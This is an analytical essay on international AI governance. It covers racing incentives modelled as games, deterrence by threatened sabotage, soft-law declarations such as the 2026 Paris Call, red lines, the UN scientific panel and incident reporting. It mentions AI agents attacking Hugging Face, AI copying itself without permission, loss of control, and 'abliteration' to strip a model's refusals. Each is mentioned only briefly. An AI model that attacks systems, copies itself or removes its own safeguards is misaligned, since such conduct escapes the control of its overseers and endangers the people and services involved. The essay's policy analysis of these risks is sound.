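Anthropic had long relied instead on the idea of a "race to the top", in which a careful developer would succeed commercially and its rivals would compete by copying its safety practices. If customers paid enough for safety, the second premise of the collective-action argument would be false. But Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer sufficient and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities.

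Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published that essay in September. He proposed three steps, which Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators ongoing access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked development. Finally, democratic governments would try to cooperate with authoritarian states, though compliance would be hard to check.

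Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for a slower pace and promised to match the first step, which involves evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Evaluators do not by themselves slow a company down, so Altman committed to the step that would least weaken his company's position in the race.

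An agreement between competitors to slow down AI development would change their incentives, but it may be illegal. UA.News reports that such an agreement could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether the law would allow one. Competition law normally benefits customers by stopping companies from agreeing to hold back, but here it may leave the government as the only party that can coordinate a slowdown.

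On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. A voluntary accord adds no penalty for breaking it, so it would not solve a prisoner's dilemma. It could help in an assurance game if the auditors' findings gave each company more confidence in the others.

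Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading developers, now want stronger rules. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only legislation could ensure wide compliance, and OpenAI called for common standards so that careful companies would not lose to reckless ones. Their positions fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant has good reason to want rules that bind everyone, including itself.

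The former White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape rules that would keep out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public and many voters distrust the companies. Anthropic could easily want both to reduce risk and to limit competition, and the details of the law matter more than the company's sincerity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. This would burden the leading company most. But he leaves regulators to decide which developers the rules cover, and a low threshold could burden small competitors.

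Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. Developers can change the probability through their safeguards, training and willingness to hold a model back. In the worked example, racing would no longer be a mistake for the two states if such measures lowered the risk each one adds from 5 points to below 3.75, but neither state could easily tell whether the other had made that reduction.

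### Winning as the safer course

Many people in American politics draw the opposite conclusion from the same argument, saying that if rivals will build powerful AI anyway, the safest course is for a democracy to build it first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking.

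This position depends on what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of everyone else. A government that fears conquest will accept dangers it would otherwise refuse. In the assurance game above, a state that fell behind lost 3. If it lost 10, racing would be the best reply to a racing rival until the added risk passed 32.5 points.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists three further arguments that supporters of racing make. The first is that people would get AI's medical and economic benefits sooner. The second is that safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, and can use the advanced ones as assistants. The third is that once AI speeds up AI research, even a small lead might quickly grow into a decisive one.

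Amodei has combined this view with caution. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and he supported controls on chip exports to China. The two aims are compatible if export controls slow the rival and the leader uses the time it gains to work on safety. The second condition is the weaker one, because a leader can just as easily use the time to extend its lead.

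### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is against a state's interest even if AGI is coming soon and would be very powerful. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. In the initial version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of these numbers matters.

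They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because they think supporters of racing underestimate the danger. Making AI obey its developers would remove only one of the catastrophic risks they discuss. It would not stop a rival from starting a war to prevent the other side from winning, or stop the winner from using obedient AI to seize power. Laws and diplomacy also take time, and new models do little to speed them up. Racing even weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. And a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

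Next, they lower a lone racer's result from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring domination. A slightly better AI might give only a slight military advantage. A long lead would also be hard to keep, since a rival state could steal the model or attack the data centre. They rate leading companies' security at about 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the highest level would reliably stop a determined major power.

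At this point they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 either way, but if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back and is sometimes better.

The third revision is decisive because it produces an assurance game. It raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the view that cooperation would bring benefits of its own and reduce the risk of war. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation is achievable. The earlier points show that a race would be bad for both sides, which a prisoner's dilemma already implies.

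Their best reply to supporters of racing is that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too, so believing that a race is unavoidable can help cause one. In 2025 they thought that no real AGI race was under way, since governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems and many companies were publishing their models. Chinese developers still published strong open-weight models in 2026, which would be odd in an all-out race, but the American government's language has moved toward racing.

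### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

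As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, a state that saw a rival getting close would start with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government that expected this response would gain little from racing. The threat removes the gain of 3 that made racing attractive in the worked example, and it requires no trust between the two sides.

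The threat has to be believable, however, and both sides have to understand it the same way. A government that doesn't think superintelligence is near may not understand why its rival would bomb a data centre over it. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas a dangerous training run looks much like a harmless one from outside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that if AI companies became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about one data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

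Sabotage would probably only buy time. Researchers would keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power, until training no longer needed a few huge buildings that an enemy could target. States might also train their AI systems to fight rivals and resist interference, which would make those systems harder to control. But an unrestrained race could also lead to war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open which course is more dangerous. The proposal looks most useful as a warning of what governments may do if they fail to agree.

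### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government's main stated reason for resisting a slowdown is that it wants to lead in AI. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also gives an economic reason. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he praised the prosperity that AI was bringing and said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". His administration calls AI "SI", for superintelligence.

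In the same speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. His position follows from a low estimate of the risk. In the worked example, a government that puts the added risk below 7.5 points should race whatever its rival does. But the size of the American lead is a poor reason to refuse caution, because in the precipice model a leader that is far ahead is in the best position to be cautious.

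China's stated objections are about fairness and exclusion. In July, President Xi Jinping said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is not a formal government position, but it is consistent with Xi's complaint.

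That suspicion has some basis. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democracies would coordinate first, and he has also argued for keeping advanced chips from China. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed after the November meeting between Trump and Xi that Washington would restrict sales of such chips. Chinese leaders could see a slowdown on these terms as China holding back while the other side races.

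Neither the US nor the Chinese government denies the danger. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an understanding between them on military decisions. They have also opened a dialogue on AI risks. Before the meeting, Bessent described the relationship as one of cooperation on risk and competition for supremacy, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". Neither side has to slow its AI development to share a warning channel, which helps explain why they could agree on one while rejecting a slowdown.

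## Common principles and how they become obligations

Governments that reject a slowdown have still signed many statements about how states and companies should develop AI. Nearly all are soft law, meaning declarations, codes and standards that set expectations but are not legally binding.

Soft law can matter before any treaty exists. In an assurance game, each state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. A public promise is weak evidence of what the rival will do, because promises are easy to make. Lawmakers also borrow from soft law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, defined "AI system" for its own principles, and the European Union used most of that wording in its AI Act, which is enforceable with large fines.

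Critics can also use a promise to judge what a company does later. In Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. No court could enforce its promises, but anyone could compare its new policy with what it had promised in Seoul.

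### What governments and companies have signed

| Text | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD members, the EU and some other countries, such as Brazil | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | All 193 members at the time, including China but not the United States, which was then outside UNESCO | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
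| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | 11 countries and the EU by February 2025, including the United States and Britain | Binding on states that ratify it |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries; the United States and Britain declined | None |
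| New Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None |

Human control appears in most of these texts, but with different meanings. UNESCO's members agreed that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. The OECD's 2024 revision calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that may cause undue harm. At Bletchley, governments only noted that problems of control might arise. A government could accept all three texts without saying whether a person must approve each action or only be able to stop the system.

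Accountability and transparency are just as common, and are usually just statements that someone should answer for a system and explain it. Developing countries have pressed most for the principle of shared benefit, which dominated the New Delhi summit. The summit's declaration offered voluntary initiatives on access to AI but no firm commitments.

Red lines are specified uses or behaviours that all parties agree to prohibit, and they are rare. UNESCO's members said nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Seoul companies agreed that each would set its own limits.

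The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted the only treaty in the table. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. A state that ratifies it must give people a remedy when AI violates their human rights and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But the treaty mainly covers public authorities and those acting for them. Each state chooses how to deal with other private companies. The treaty excludes national defence, and states may exempt national security. It would therefore have done little about OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

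The treaty also has fewer governments behind it than any other intergovernmental text in the table, partly because fewer than 60 states took part in drafting it. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) warns that moving principles into this treaty may produce more binding commitments but could repel states that see it as the product of a closed negotiation.

States can decline to sign even a vague text for opposite reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much governments agree. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* calls the February 2025 statement a vague agreement that did almost nothing for safety. It still went too far for the American vice-president, JD Vance, who told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain wanted the text to do more. Downing Street said it lacked practical clarity on global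 governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The governments at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation* reports that the British minister Michelle Donelan acknowledged there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise. The usual justification for acting anyway is the precautionary principle.

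The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments must still decide which measures to take.

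The Rio Declaration of 1992 is not binding, but states later wrote its precautionary principle into treaties. Under the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a country may refuse to import a living genetically modified organism even if scientists are not certain that it is harmful. Turning the principle into an obligation took eight years, and it worked partly because the protocol specified which government makes which decision.

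In its September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face incident, the UN's scientific panel on AI similarly refused to treat uncertainty about loss of control as reassuring. The panel's mandate is to inform governments without prescribing policy, so governments decide how much precaution that uncertainty justifies.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Suppose a new model could help researchers find a cure but also help a terrorist design a virus. Releasing it might kill people, but so might withholding it. A rule against any step that might cause grave harm would forbid both, and people who claim to follow such a rule are usually ignoring one of the two risks.

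Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that the Rio Declaration's version is weaker than the one Sunstein attacks, because it calls only for cost-effective measures. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrows the principle further, to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the cautious option gives up little that people care about, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions, but the second is disputed because many people expect AI to bring large medical and economic gains.

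This reply answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, but its cost-effectiveness condition is hard to apply. Suppose a safety test delays a model by three months, and 20,000 people die because medical research is delayed. If the test is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, it saves more lives than are lost to the delay only if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure so small a change, so the condition brings back much of the uncertainty that precaution was supposed to get around.

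Precaution is most useful where a measure imposes little burden or is easy to undo. A developer can test a model first and still publish its weights later, but it can never recall weights it has already published. Precaution is much less useful for deciding on a pause of several years, which could itself do serious and lasting harm.

### Five tests for a usable principle

A principle becomes usable when people can tell whether someone has broken it. Five questions help to show how close it is to that point:

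1. Who is bound?
2. What must they do or not do?
3. Above what threshold does the duty apply?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?

The principle that AI must remain under human control does not specify who must act, what they must do, who checks, how often, or what happens if they fail. A rule that specifies all of this might require any company that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model to show a national inspector twice a year that it can stop every copy it runs within ten minutes. A company that failed the inspection could not release another model until it passed.

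Even that rule could be a bad one, because the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. The EU's AI Act uses a similar proxy, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power, the threshold can miss a dangerous new model and still cover a harmless old one. The Institute for Law & AI, on its page for *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule fails because such a proxy stops working. Someone therefore needs the authority to revise the threshold.

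### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting resulted in a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Official sources disagree about which governments signed. The Government of the Netherlands' copy of the declaration, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, citing the Élysée, lists only six, and reports that Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting but does not include them among the signatories. The Dutch list matches the list of governments that attended, so the Dutch ministry probably listed the attendees as signatories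 by mistake.

Six is the better count, because two of the three governments' own accounts support the shorter list. Japan stayed out of the document because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the prime minister joined the call but mentions no signature.

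Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Dutch list has nine because it omits Japan's Sakana AI. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relays the Canadian government's list, adds four civil-society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

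### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The table applies the first, second and fourth tests. The other two have the same result throughout: the only threshold for the duties is the undefined term "frontier models", and no clause has a penalty.

| Commitment | Who makes it | How firm it is | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | All signatories | A promise with no date | Nobody named |
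| Publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format | All signatories | Firm, but signatories judge what is sensitive | The public, in part |
| Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | Firm where such standards exist | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | They "recognize the need" | Nobody named |
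| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Firm | Nobody named |
| Support independent evaluation of models | Developers | "Where appropriate", and consistent with existing practice | Qualified independent evaluators |
| Have the means to shut down models within their control | Developers | Firm, but with no time limit | Nobody named |
| Deal with the removal of safeguards | Developers | They acknowledge the risk | Nobody named |
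| Monitor risks continuously and protect internal researchers who report them | Developers | They recognise its importance and will work on a governance structure | "Independent oversight", not defined |
| Share information, report incidents and build early warning systems | All signatories | Firm in general terms, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring a cooperation mechanism | Nobody named |
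| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels without retaliation | Governments | Firm | Nobody named |

The shutdown clause is the most concrete of the developers' promises. It covers products on sale as well as training and internal use, where the July incident happened. But OpenAI could already shut down its models in July and noticed the problem too late, so a company could keep this promise and still have the same accident. The clause also excludes copies outside a developer's control, which include most copies of open-weight models. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing an open-weight model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but they promise nothing specific about it.

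The promise to comply with national standards adds less than it appears to, because companies already have to obey binding standards and have nothing to comply with in countries that lack them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are American companies, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

The whistleblower clause has a similar gap. Governments can keep this promise by passing a law, and anyone can check whether they have. But the six governments don't include the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

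*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes two American bills that show how legislators could turn clauses like these into duties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an imminent or catastrophic-risk event. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The signatories in Paris committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems but set no deadline for reports.

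### The case for starting with promises

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk, which is the third test. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa says he has nothing against the declaration's content, but that without regulators to follow it up, "it will never work".

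Supporters see the declaration as a first step. Macron said in an interview that France and its partners were creating the beginning of regulation for frontier AI, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). A declaration has practical advantages over a treaty. Companies can sign it alongside governments, it needs no ratification, and signatories can find out which evaluation methods work before anyone makes them compulsory.

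Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this order for the United States in 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models to a new standards body for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the body's tests proved effective and robust, every frontier model, including those from abroad, would have to pass them to enter the American market. The plan fits the five tests much better than the Paris Call does, because it names the bodies that test and the consequence of failing. But it gives no date for making the body's tests compulsory, so a company that disliked them could keep arguing that they were not ready.

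Past experience supports both sides. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Sixteen months later, California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks and lets the state fine those that don't follow them. Internationally, however, the next summit, held in Paris in 2025, did not build on Seoul. The petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying of Paris that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". According to Olson, Tegmark thinks governments should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results.

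Starting with voluntary commitments is therefore worthwhile when a legislature is ready to make them binding, and the Paris Call would be stronger if its six governments had set a date for doing so. One common argument for starting this way, that companies would refuse anything stricter, has also weakened. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded on the same day for strict limits.

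### The Call for Control

The Paris signatories cite the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as one of the efforts they are building on. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but at the launch they did not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

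Every government that signed the November declaration in Paris, except France, had already supported this September call. Ten companies also joined in Paris, but 15 of the countries that had supported the call did not sign the declaration.

In September, the leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. No company signed, and a company cannot make a test mandatory for its rivals. The leaders could have promised to pass laws requiring such tests in their own countries, but did not. They also asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise.

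Finally, the leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This goes further than the Paris Call on the last three tests because it includes thresholds, a means of checking and a response, though all three are still only ideas. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders did not specify thresholds, set up an agency or make testing compulsory. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the proposal, but only member states can act on it.

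### Red lines

Scientists had already asked for firmer limits in 2024, when a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Venice. Futurism reports that the group called for agreement on red lines and on what to do when someone crosses them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which CeSIA helped organise, followed in September 2025. Its supporters, who include Nobel laureates, want governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

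On the five tests, this call is clear about who should act and by when, and it demands enforcement. It leaves the prohibited acts, the thresholds and the inspectors to negotiation. That is reasonable for a petition, whose supporters cannot bind anyone, but most of the difficult work remains. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call contains a specific prohibition, although governments adopted both within four months of the deadline.

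Some red lines would be much easier to write than others. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons restricts how AI is used, so a government can comply by deciding not to build such a system. It is harder to ban AI from copying itself without permission, because this is a behaviour that a developer may not know about until it happens, when a ban is too late to prevent it. A usable rule would instead require evidence before training continues or a model goes into use, such as a score below a fixed threshold on a standard test. Negotiators would then again have to choose a threshold and someone to run the test.

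Britain has proposed the next attempt. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations at the start of December 2026 to accept that humans must always retain control over AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It would cover the ability to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI away from bad actors. The United States and China belong to the G20, which gives the plan a wider reach than the Paris Call. Burnham's four points contain no thresholds either, but Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

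## Shared scientific assessment, incident warning and emergency contact

States can work together to establish facts about AI risk, report incidents and talk in a crisis without giving up control of their own AI. None of this requires a government to slow its companies down or admit inspectors, so governments that reject a treaty can still accept it. The American government is wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, supports talks with China but wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

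### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The Secretary-General chose the nominees from applicants to an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments.

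No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, told The National and other outlets that the members come from 37 countries, so only three countries have two members. This range makes it hard to dismiss the panel as a club of rich states, but the nationality limit allows the United States and China, which dominate frontier AI, at most four members between them.

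The panel reviews existing research and does not run its own experiments. It can't demand documents from a company or test an unreleased model. Its findings must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe what a safety test can detect but may not tell governments to require it. Military AI is outside its mandate.

The panel sent its preliminary report to all 193 UN member states on 1 July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, the report found that the complexity of tasks AI could handle was doubling every four to seven months. It also found that AI was speeding up drug and vaccine development, but that nobody yet knew whether productivity gains would lead to broader growth. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, said there was no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

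Ressa said the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. That rule makes the report harder to dispute, but it delays warnings about new dangers because scientists have not had time to agree on them. If the report doesn't mention a danger, that is therefore weak evidence that the danger does not exist.

### How the panel compares with earlier assessments

The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists review published research and governments approve the summary line by line. Approval takes a long time, but a government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily reject the findings later.

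The International AI Safety Report is an older assessment specific to AI, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Bengio leads it, and about 100 experts contribute. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 1988 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
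| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | No approval of the text |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to seven years | About once a year, with short updates between editions | Once a year, with briefs on single topics |

The IPCC's history is a warning that shared scientific assessment can be slow. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recalls that climate scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988. In 1995, fifteen years after the first Villach meeting, it concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate.

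The article, written about a month before a November 2024 meeting of AI safety institutes, describes a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The UN would build agreement among governments, while a smaller body would assess extreme risks on a shorter timetable and contribute its work to the UN's. The present arrangement is close to this. Bengio has a leading role in both assessments, which makes it easy for them to share work but gives governments a less independent second opinion than they might expect from two reports.

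### When the evidence comes too late

At the rates in the July report, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle grows three- to eightfold in the year between reports, which is enough to make a careful assessment out of date. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, even the slower rate would mean more than thousandfold growth, though nobody should expect the trend to last that long.

The panel published its first report ten days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It published a brief on the attack about ten weeks afterwards, which is fast for a UN body. Briefs can shorten the delay between an incident and its assessment, but some delay is unavoidable because experts need time to establish what happened.

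Shared scientific assessments need information that companies hold. The July report found that safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies choose to disclose. Outside researchers can't study a model that its developer keeps private. The OECD article reports that industry produced 51 notable models in 2023, while universities produced 15. It also cites a review that found major developers published almost nothing about their models' effects on society. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia also fell, from 42% in 2011 to less than 20% in 2022.

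Selective disclosure can mislead a panel even if every published result is true. Suppose companies run ten safety tests and publish all seven good results but only one of the three bad ones. The failure rate in the public record is then 12.5%, while the real rate is 30%. A panel that only reviews publications cannot correct this. A panel can, however, say that results are missing and draw on government institutes that test models themselves.

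### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and was due to last two days. Companies, academics and civil-society groups took part alongside governments. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador called it the first UN platform for discussing AI governance, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said developing countries feared they might never catch up because AI was moving so fast.

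Under the resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments do not negotiate a binding text. The Dialogue could therefore present the panel's report to every government, but it could not commit any of them to act on it. It also did not settle whether the UN needs a stronger body. In September, the leaders behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models were still asking UN members to explore creating one. Governments are to meet again in New York in 2027.

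### What aviation does with its mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot or controller describes a mistake, and NASA removes the names and publishes the lesson. The aviation regulator will generally not fine people or suspend their licences for unintentional, non-criminal mistakes that they report within ten days. NASA is a good choice to run the system because it has no power to punish pilots.

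Stricter international rules govern aircraft accidents. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation. The countries where it was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Investigators start with the flight recorders, which manufacturers must install.

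AI has no equivalent. The OECD and the AI Incident Database track reported problems, but according to the OECD article, their hundreds of entries cover only a small part of the total. Some laws now require companies to report incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident count only if they cause death or injury, so developers may not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Those reports go to authorities in California or Brussels, and neither text requires anyone to warn a country outside the EU. The Paris Call promises early warning systems but sets no deadline.

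Countries also need to mean the same thing when they call a model dangerous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, founded it with the EU in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and it took its present name in December 2025. Its members have tested the same models in several languages and compared how much the results depend on how each institute runs the test. If one institute reports that a model can break into a power company's computers, another could repeat the measurement. The network helps members agree on methods, but it does not oblige anyone to report an incident, and China was not a founding member.

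### Why companies and states keep quiet

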